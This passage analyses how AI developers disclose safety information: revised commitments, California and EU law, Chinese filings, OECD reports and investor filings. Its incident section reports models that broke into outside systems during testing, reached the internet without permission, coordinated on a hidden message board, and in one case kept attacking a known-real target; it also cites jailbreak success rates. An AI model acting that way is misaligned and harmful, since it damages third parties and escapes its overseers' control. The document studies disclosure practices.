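Microsoft's change has the clearest link to regulation. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least every twelve months, and California requires one at least annually, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Microsoft could have continued its more frequent discussions, but it adopted the legal minimum as its new standard.

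xAI's new text refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which is the language of the EU rules. It gained legal vocabulary and lost a number that outsiders could check. The old threshold was undemanding, since it allowed the model to be dishonest almost half the time, but a reader could at least tell whether xAI had met it.

Anthropic gave a different reason. It wanted promises that one company could realistically keep while its competitors did not make them. This argument is about competition and would apply with or without a disclosure law.

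Legal duties may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. If a company can be sued for breaking a specific promise but not a vague one, a careful lawyer will prefer vague promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. This allegation is not a legal finding.

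The overall figures do not show that promises weakened faster after California's law took effect. Zhu found that weakenings, removals and relocations made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions published before 1 January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%, but the companies in the two periods differed. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revisions with an account both before and after that date. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%.

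### Why this is weaker than a natural experiment

Researchers could compare hundreds of companies under China's 2008 reporting mandate with hundreds outside it. California's law offers no such comparison group, because the smaller developers below its thresholds are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would have done without the law.

The smaller companies also had new duties. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes another Californian law that came into force on the same day. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering 12 kinds of information, with a few exemptions for specialised uses such as aviation and national security. If companies now reveal more about their data, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of this law from that of the EU's requirement to publish a training summary.

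The law's start date is also an unreliable dividing line, as was the European reporting directive's. Zhu's comparison counts every revision before January as pre-law, even if the company wrote it with the law in mind.

Other pressures changed during 2026. Models became more capable, which gave developers more risks to report. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring for such behaviour during training and evaluation. If developers publish more about testing accidents after August 2026, the reason could just as easily be the accidents as EU enforcement.

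*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists basic choices that California still faces as it implements SB 53, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed those companies' frameworks should be. Documents from the law's first year may therefore reflect companies' guesses about what the state will accept.

The effect of disclosure laws would be easier to see in a company that used to publish little than in Anthropic or OpenAI, which issued system cards before any law required them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card. If xAI had published a safety report at the launch of every new frontier model since January 2026, California's law would be a likely explanation, especially if the reports covered only what the law requires.

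## Disclosure after incidents

After an accident, companies may have only days to decide what to publish, whereas they know months in advance when a disclosure law will take effect. Accidents are therefore a useful test of legitimacy theory's claim that companies disclose more when an event threatens their standing. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during internal testing or research.

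### Five incidents

The table covers five of the best-documented cases. The second column gives the date when the company linked its own model to the intrusion.

| When it happened | When the company knew | Whom it told first | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
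| From April: Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | 24 July | The test contractor and the affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| By late July: Meta's model enters one company's systems | Probably late July | Unclear | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| May: Google's model enters three companies' systems | Late July | The three companies and federal authorities, order unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
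| 18 June (19 June in Australia): OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare statistics portal | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and Anthropic's dates come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For Meta and Google, the second column relies on a statement by Irregular, an Israeli company that ran the tests for both of them and for Anthropic. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that Irregular's spokesperson said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* gives the same date for Google, but the date for Meta is an inference.

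### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's date is 20 July, but a reader could choose one of several earlier dates. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of a server, and a day later they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

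Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the agents' messages as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the messages' significance. Structural secrecy could explain the delay without anyone having decided to hide anything, though a company has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

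One detail supports OpenAI's account. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI probably would not have asked if it had already suspected its own agents.

The date of a company's first announcement is also a poor guide to when it discloses the most important facts. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and called the findings preliminary. The statement left out the message board, which the company first described at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI's staff had disabled 311 software repositories that the agents used for the board. The company therefore already knew about the board when it published the statement, though it may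 have wanted to understand it before describing it.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report seeing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

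OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the engagement. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report notes. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not confirm when OpenAI knew about the incident, because they did not examine how the company investigated it.

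Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict that any invited investigator faces. They worried that a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an invited investigator is still likely to be somewhat gentler than an uninvited one.

### Who raised each case

Anthropic is the only developer in the table that announced an incident before a victim or journalist did. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic calls its review "proactive", which is fair in relation to the victims but less so in relation to the rest of the industry, since OpenAI's announcement prompted the review.

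Victims made two of the cases public. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the attack, before it knew whose model was responsible. The company had reason to be quick because it wanted users to replace their access tokens. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare case, but his government knew about it only because OpenAI had written to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

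Journalists raised the other two cases. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) puts Mann's story first and Meta's confirmation second. The order matters because Meta would belong with Anthropic if it had disclosed the incident first. The press accounts disagree about the day. Osmonbekov dates the story to Thursday 6 August, while Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) dates Meta's statement to the Wednesday.

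Anthropic, Meta and Google all spoke after OpenAI had, so none of the five cases shows a developer announcing an incident before anyone outside the company had raised the subject.

### Fear of discovery

OpenAI had good reason to expect exposure in July. By the time it contacted Hugging Face on the 20th, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI went public the next day. It could also have done so to repair its legitimacy, and this case doesn't provide a way to distinguish between the two motives.

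Anthropic faced less risk of discovery, at least until it told other people. From 27 July, Irregular and two of the affected organisations knew about the intrusions and could have gone to the press. Anthropic published three days later, perhaps to get ahead of a leak. But a company that cared only about avoiding discovery could have skipped the review, in which Anthropic's staff had to search 141,006 test runs to find the six relevant ones.

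Google's conduct is the hardest for legitimacy theory to explain. It learned of its incidents in late July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already under scrutiny. It decided not to tell the public and stayed silent for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal asked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the story on Friday, 18 September. If a threat to the industry were enough to make a company disclose, we would expect Google to have done so in August.

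A defender of the theory could reply that nobody had connected Google with the problem, so its legitimacy was not yet in danger. That makes the theory fit, but the theory then becomes a claim that companies disclose because they fear discovery.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the intrusions publicly because they had caused no harm. Google also did not regard them as a failure of the model's values, since the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. One of Anthropic's three incidents ended in the same way, but Anthropic disclosed it publicly.

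Google's answers to the Journal also show that it had the facts. It explained how the model got in and confirmed that it had told the victims, so Dye's reason for silence does not account for Google's seven weeks without a public statement.

### Reassurance, imitation and law

Much of what the companies published reads like legitimacy repair. The title of OpenAI's first post describes OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners in dealing with the incident, and the post ends with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, most of them flattering to Anthropic. Meta told Fortune that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

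Anthropic disclosed that one of its models kept attacking a company after recognising that the target was probably real. It also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of another incident. Meta disclosed much less. According to NPR (2026), it would not give further details of what its model had done, and it issued its statement on the day it announced a new coding product. But Mann's sources said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

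OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to be candid. It called the incident "unprecedented" evidence of advanced hacking ability and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. An incident that reveals a safety problem can also show how capable an AI model is, so an economic model could also predict that OpenAI would publish.

The evidence of imitation is weak. OpenAI announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would assess its models' behaviour, and Anthropic said a day later that it was discussing an outside review with METR. One day is too short for Anthropic to have copied the idea. More likely, both companies turned to an evaluator they already knew. Anthropic also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but Google went seven weeks without using Anthropic's post as a template.

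OpenAI's disclosure probably led to other disclosures mainly by spreading information. It prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified its other clients within days. If the dates are right, Meta and Google may have learned of their own incidents because a competitor had disclosed a different one. The oil companies Patten studied wrote more about the environment after the Exxon Valdez spill, but the AI developers also searched for incidents of their own.

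Legal requirements explain little of what companies have told the public about incidents. California's incident rule and the EU Code of Practice call for reports to authorities, which a company can make without publishing anything. Google and Anthropic both signed the Code but made opposite choices about whether to inform the public. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal disclosure duties for model tests. The letter was a sign that the incidents had made new regulation more likely.

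### The Medicare email

The Medicare case shows that a company can disclose an incident and still anger the people it tells. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers tabled in the Australian parliament in November, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am Australian time, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Staff noticed it the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

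AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Albanese criticised the delay and the manner of the notice. However, his own announcement came 43 days after 12 August, and OpenAI had told his government 14 days before that announcement. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government had its own reputation to protect, since its security agencies had not detected the intrusion.

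OpenAI's email followed the usual practice of security researchers, who privately tell a system's owner about a flaw so that the owner can fix it. OpenAI had done the same with JFrog in July. Google similarly likened its incidents to a bug bounty, in which companies reward outsiders for finding weaknesses. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, because the people who handle these incidents share a profession and its habits.

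Private disclosure works less well when an AI developer reports a flaw that its own model exploited. A website's owner can decide whether to keep its flaws secret, but an AI agent's unauthorised behaviour also concerns regulators and the developer's other customers, and a private email to the victim doesn't inform them.

In the week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. The timing is consistent with legitimacy repair. If OpenAI disclosed the next incident in less than 29 days, that would be better evidence than the framework that its conduct had changed.

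### The incidents missing from the table

The table can include only incidents that somebody disclosed. This is its main weakness as evidence, and it biases the table towards legitimacy theory. A company that stays silent under pressure is evidence against the theory, but the table omits that company if nobody else discloses the incident.

Suppose twelve developers each discover an incident in the same month. Three announce it, journalists expose two, and seven keep quiet. A researcher counting only the five public cases would conclude that 60% of developers disclosed their incidents, when the true figure is 25%.

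The real cases show a similar bias in the delays. A researcher who compiled the table on 1 September would have found three incidents, all made public within about two weeks of the developer learning of them. The researcher would have missed the two cases with the longest delays, although Google had by then known about its incidents for a month and OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal for at least 20 days. Slow disclosures enter such a table late, so the companies in it look quicker than they are.

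A company that is still investigating cannot offer complete reassurance. On 28 July OpenAI said that it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face attack. It documented the Medicare intrusion within about two weeks, and Engadget reports that it has since disclosed that its agents hacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. The July statement was carefully limited and may have been accurate, but it covered only what OpenAI had found by then.

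Victims do not reliably detect incidents either. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. Many incidents may be found only if developers search their own records, and some developers search harder than others. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, which may be one reason the company appears in the table twice. A developer that never searches will have nothing to disclose and will seem safer than one that does.

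All four developers in the table are American, so it offers no evidence about whether Chinese, European or state-backed developers have had similar incidents, or whom they would tell. Colville's examples show that Chinese companies have described misbehaving agents in technical papers. But an intrusion into someone else's system might be harder to trace if the developer ran the test itself and reported only to a state database. Three of the five cases here passed through the same foreign contractor, which had several competing clients, so there were more ways for others to find out.

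Irregular could help measure the bias by publishing the number of developers it notified in late July, without naming them. Researchers could then compare that number with the number of those developers that have since told the public.

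## Reports written for regulators, evaluators and investors

Google told federal authorities and three hacked companies about its model's intrusions before it told the public. Developers routinely make restricted disclosures like this, not only after accidents. They file assessments with regulators, give government testers early access to models and describe risks to investors. The public sees some of this material in full, some in summary and some not at all.

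### Filing a chatbot in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The process has five main steps:

1. The company tests its model for the 31 risks in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. According to the China Media Project, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every language and type of content the service offers, and must update the bank at least once a month.
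2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and checks that the model refuses the right questions without refusing too many harmless ones. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that this can involve 20,000 to 70,000 questions.
3. It writes a safety assessment that describes its sources of training data and its security measures.
4. It submits the material to officials, who typically take two to five months to review it. A company that fails may have to start again, which can stretch the process to about a year.
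5. If the regulator accepts the filing, it adds the product to a list that it publishes periodically.

Most outsiders see only the list. Alibaba has 67 entries, Huawei has ten, and Inspur, a server manufacturer, has 28. An entry shows that officials accepted the filing, but a reader can't tell whether the model passed easily or only after several rounds of corrections.

A long filing is also weak evidence of careful testing. When ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors for help with a filing, they quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write all the documents in 15 working days while the start-up worked on its model. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, since the person who writes the assessment may know little about the system. Large developers have their own compliance staff and probably don't need such vendors,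 but only the regulator can compare their filings with those of a start-up.

Companies have reasons to file besides permission to launch. Many Chinese cities give rewards, research money or subsidised computing only to companies that have completed a filing, which makes the regulator an unusually powerful audience.

#### What the regulator asks about

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reliable.

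Colville, writing for the China Media Project, argues that the political tests come first. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to the state. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, a subject the sample questions associate with separatism. Models from Z.ai and DeepSeek gave only a stock answer about government support for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's named some programmes.

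ChinaTalk reports that Chinese regulators rarely emphasise chemical or biological weapons or misaligned models. Leading Chinese companies have done poorly on tests of such risks, and officials have reacted little. If China published every filing, readers would therefore learn a lot about content filters but probably little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Anonymous results from CAICT

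CAICT, the state institute that tests and certifies models, belongs to the industry ministry. It recruits companies with the help of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that the ministry guides.

In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai's GLM family. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Zhang and colleagues note that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

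CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports, according to ChinAI, but readers can still infer some information from the totals. Eleven of the 15 models were medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. But a customer choosing between two Qwen models cannot tell from this which is safer.

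Other findings are even harder to use. CAICT reported that harmful output increased by 200% when testers tried to manipulate one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, but it did not name the model. It also did not give the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether harmful output rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT does sometimes name the model. For example, it and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

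Anonymity probably persuades more companies to take part, since they won't lose customers over a bad result. But it also removes the pressure to improve that the unravelling models predict, because customers can't avoid the AI models that did badly if they don't know which ones they are. CAICT's certificates could make this worse, because a company can advertise a certificate and keep quiet about a poor score.

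Outsiders have trouble working out what CAICT tests. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* missed the detailed tests of coding models, and so suggested that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed. It contrasted the first round, in April 2024, which covered subjects such as power-seeking, with a May 2025 update that seemed to cover only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A later issue corrected the mistake. An ordinary customer is unlikely to find results that were missed by a specialist who translates CAICT's reports.

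### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Z.ai, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the same industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the vulnerabilities they found.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares this text with the Seoul commitments made seven months earlier. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find flaws and to be open about the models' abilities and limits, sometimes in identical words. But the Seoul text centres on thresholds of dangerous capability and what a company will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text puts more weight on data security, infrastructure and open-source models.

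Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. The others may have been more willing to sign a similar promise at home because it had official backing. Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could therefore hope to influence the next rule, or at least avoid being the only large developer to refuse.

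Singer sees the similar wording as a sign of agreement between Chinese and Western developers. Colville disputes this in the China Media Project article, arguing that Chinese officials and Western researchers mean different things by "safety". Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the filing standard, which includes political tests, so they knew how the regulator used the word. Colville's objection has merit, but it does not apply to the whole text, because a promise to look for vulnerabilities means much the same thing in China as in the West.

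A second version, in July 2025, moved closer to Western concerns by asking signatories to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the second.

The commitments mention openness towards the public as well as the government, but they have produced little public evidence. DeepSeek's record is a better test of them than the finding that only 3.6% of Chinese releases had a published safety result, because that count began in 2021, before the commitments were made. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, but the company has not published the results. If the report is correct, DeepSeek has kept its promise to test its models but not its promise to be open.

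### What visitors to Chinese laboratories heard

Anecdotes suggest that some staff at Chinese developers also pay attention to foreign evaluators. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of visits by a group of British and American writers and AI experts in 2026. A researcher who trained AI agents said the team took some of its cues on safety from METR. Another used the work of Western analysts, including SemiAnalysis, to judge new models, and said people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable.

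These remarks came from a few employees who were trying to impress their visitors. One of the hosts told a Beijing newspaper that such exchanges could help spread Chinese models abroad, and hoped companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt them. A host with that aim has a commercial reason to tell an American visitor that they admire METR, whether or not they do.

Technicians at Moonshot also told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated", and a developer at another company said the main difficulty with its agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The staff would probably have left these remarks out if they had only wanted to reassure their guests. Even so, although some staff read METR's work, none described sending METR a model to test.

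### Government testers in the United States and Britain

In August 2024 the American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many of the same developers' models. Both institutes have also had tools that ordinary users do not get, as in the work on classifiers.

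The public learns about this work mainly through developers' system cards, which may summarise the tests, and through accounts that the institutes may publish themselves. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes had tested the model before its launch but published the report four weeks afterwards.

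Neither institute can force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, so both depend on the developers' cooperation. This gives them a reason to be tactful, because a government institute that publicly embarrassed a developer might get less access next time. METR's reviewers admitted to a similar worry about their investigation of OpenAI.

Evaluators don't need a developer's help to test a model whose weights are open. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The institute may not be impartial, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win foreign customers. But DeepSeek had no say over whether the results appeared, whereas a developer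 with an unreleased model can negotiate over what becomes public.

### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit in Japan in May 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them. The first version had 39 questions. Although the reports are public, many companies write them mainly for governments and business partners.

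#### Who reports

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American organisations seven. Canadian and German organisations wrote two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. The contributors included telecoms companies, a Korean preparatory school and several leading AI developers.

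The table compares the six reporting companies that the Transparency Index team also approached. The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues, and the third column shows whether the OECD had published a 2026 report by 19 November.

| Company | Pages in first report | Reported again in 2026 | 2025 Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | Yes | Declined |
| OpenAI | 30 | Yes | 35 |
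| Google | 28 | Apparently | 41 |
| Amazon | 23 | Not yet | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 12 | Not yet | 66 |
| Anthropic | 10 | Yes | 46 |

The two shortest reports came from the two companies with the highest Index scores, so length is a poor guide to openness. Microsoft declined to answer the Index's questions but wrote the longest report for the OECD. The Index ranks companies and asks for specific facts about data and computing, while the OECD does not rank them and lets each company decide how much detail to give.

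Other participants also dislike rankings. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff from 11 (seven Japanese and four American) of the first 19 organisations to report. When the researchers presented a sample ranking at a later meeting, some attendees objected strongly.

#### Who does not report

Meta, xAI, Apple and Mistral had not published a report by 19 November 2026, and nor had any Chinese company. Meta and Mistral knew about the framework, because both had helped to design it. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the design group had reported when Bogen and colleagues wrote.

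In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework. OECD (2026) lists Mistral among more than 50 organisations that pledged to report under it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere made the same pledge and had reported by early October.

The absence of Chinese companies shows little about their willingness to report, because they may not be eligible. An organisation can take part only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

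#### Why companies take part

Ema and colleagues found five audiences for the reports: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. Some companies wanted recognition from the G7, and others hoped to influence legislation. Companies that sell to businesses wanted to help customers assess them as suppliers. Many participants said reporting had made departments talk to each other. Participants spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, which makes frank answers more likely. However, the sample included only companies that had chosen to report.

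Participation also seems to depend on encouragement from a home government. Japan, which started the process, accounted for nine of the 25 reports published in 2025, and France for none. In 2026 France held the G7 presidency and promoted the new version, and ten of the 35 reports published that year by 19 November were French. The simpler form may have attracted small French companies, but companies elsewhere could use it too, and the number of German reports fell from two to one.

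Investors do not yet seem to be an important audience. One interviewee told Ema and colleagues that shareholders could become a strong driving force if they came to value the reports, which implies that they did not value them at the time.

#### What the reports add

A Hiroshima report may add little if the company already publishes a lot. Some interviewees had mostly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new material. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of large models relied heavily on their own system cards and policies, and that others mainly linked to them. A Japanese telecoms company with no system cards to cite may disclose more new information, even if its report is less impressive.

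The answers were also hard to check. Companies described programmes for attacking their own models but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many of the questions covered only whether a company did something, not how.

### Annual reports and prospectuses

A listed company can be sued for misleading investors, so it might describe its risks more carefully in an annual report than in a voluntary one.

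*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. Its 2025 figures cover 1,561 reports from 884 of these companies. Of those reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% did so substantively. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, so a statement such as "AI may impact our business" would not qualify.

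The 4.3% may be slightly too low, because each report received the rating that most of its passages had, so a company whose report had one detailed passage and five vague ones would not count. But the gap between the two figures is too wide for this to explain much of it. The corpus covers six full years and part of a seventh, and only seven reports in it described harm that AI had already caused.

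Few of these companies build large AI models, but most are customers of companies that do, which makes the result relevant to the audience account. If a bank's shareholders accept a vague sentence about AI, the bank has less reason to demand detailed evidence from its AI supplier.

#### Listed AI developers

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to American securities filings to check whether the company responsible had already warned investors about that type of risk. In half of the cases, the company had not warned them before the incident and did not do so in its next filing.

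Whether companies had disclosed a type of risk before it caused harm depended on who was harmed. When a system failed, made errors or came under attack, Alphabet had already disclosed the type of risk in 66% of cases, Meta in 61% and Microsoft in 60%. For harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to independent news media, the figures were 0%, 4% and 0%. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

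Much of this difference comes from American law, which requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can be sued if its chatbot harms a user, but it is hard to sue one for weakening the press. Alphabet is also so large that a single incident rarely affects its value.

Even the higher figures overstate how much companies disclosed, because a general warning counted as disclosure if it covered the right type of risk. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents to investors. Their warnings have become broader, however. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This need not mean that companies have become more candid, because a broad warning is easy to include and may help a company defend itself if investors later sue.

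For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that an AI system might act against human goals. None of the top 100 acknowledged that competition between developers could lead them to release unsafe systems. AI researchers commonly worry about this, but a company that acknowledged it in an annual report would be admitting that its own strategy might be dangerous.

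Both studies sampled listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

#### Z.ai and MiniMax

A private developer has to disclose more when it sells shares to the public. When Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, each had to publish a prospectus describing its material risks and any major lawsuits. These included matters such as the copyright suit that Disney and other film studios had brought against MiniMax in 2025, and the American export restrictions imposed on Z.ai the same year. Both could cost shareholders a lot of money, but they are unrelated to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

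Z.ai has published more safety information than MiniMax, and their listings can't explain the difference because both companies are subject to the same stock exchange's rules. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and has come closer than any other Chinese developer to publishing a full set of dangerous-capability tests. It has also said publicly that NetEase, a Chinese technology company, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

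### Does private reporting replace public reporting?

In the United States, AI developers that report privately mostly report publicly too. Anthropic and OpenAI give government testers early access, publish system cards and send reports to the OECD. Some of the same work serves all three purposes, because a company that has already tested a model for a government institute can add a summary to its system card with little extra effort.

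In China, reporting to the regulator looks more like a replacement for publishing. Companies send the regulator long assessments and publish almost nothing from them. But the filing duty does not prevent a company from publishing, since all nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count operate under the same filing rules and Z.ai still published much more about dangerous capabilities than the others. Filings also can't replace public tests for biological weapons or loss of control if the regulator does not ask about those risks.

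A filing could still indirectly reduce what a company tells the public. Once a company has satisfied the regulator, it may see little point in also writing for the public, which has less power over it, particularly if people take the regulator's approval as proof of safety. Researchers could test this by comparing what a Chinese developer publishes about models that needed a filing with what it publishes about equally capable models that it released only for download. If filings replace public reports, the developer should publish more safety information about the download-only models.

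Europe may soon provide another test of whether confidential reports are replacing public ones. Signatories of the Code of Practice must now give the AI Office a fuller report on each of their most advanced models than they must give the public. If OpenAI's and Google's system cards become shorter while their confidential reports grow, that would be evidence of replacement. The public can measure only the system cards, so the AI Office would have to say whether it had received the missing material.

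## Company histories under different kinds of ownership

Comparing two companies, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, can rule out a simple explanation even when there are too few developers for statistical analysis.

### What a few cases can refute

One clear exception refutes the rule that every developer with a foreign listing publishes its safety results, but not the weaker claim that a foreign listing makes publication more likely. Suppose 80% of developers with a foreign listing publish their results, compared with 40% of the others. A researcher who picked three foreign-listed developers at random would still find at least one that does not publish about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

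Hand-picked cases also can't show the size of an effect, because researchers tend to pick surprising ones. Suppose 16 of 20 listed developers publish safety information, but only eight of 20 private ones do. If a researcher describes two listed companies that don't publish and two private ones that do, each account will be accurate, but together they will wrongly suggest that private developers are more likely to publish.

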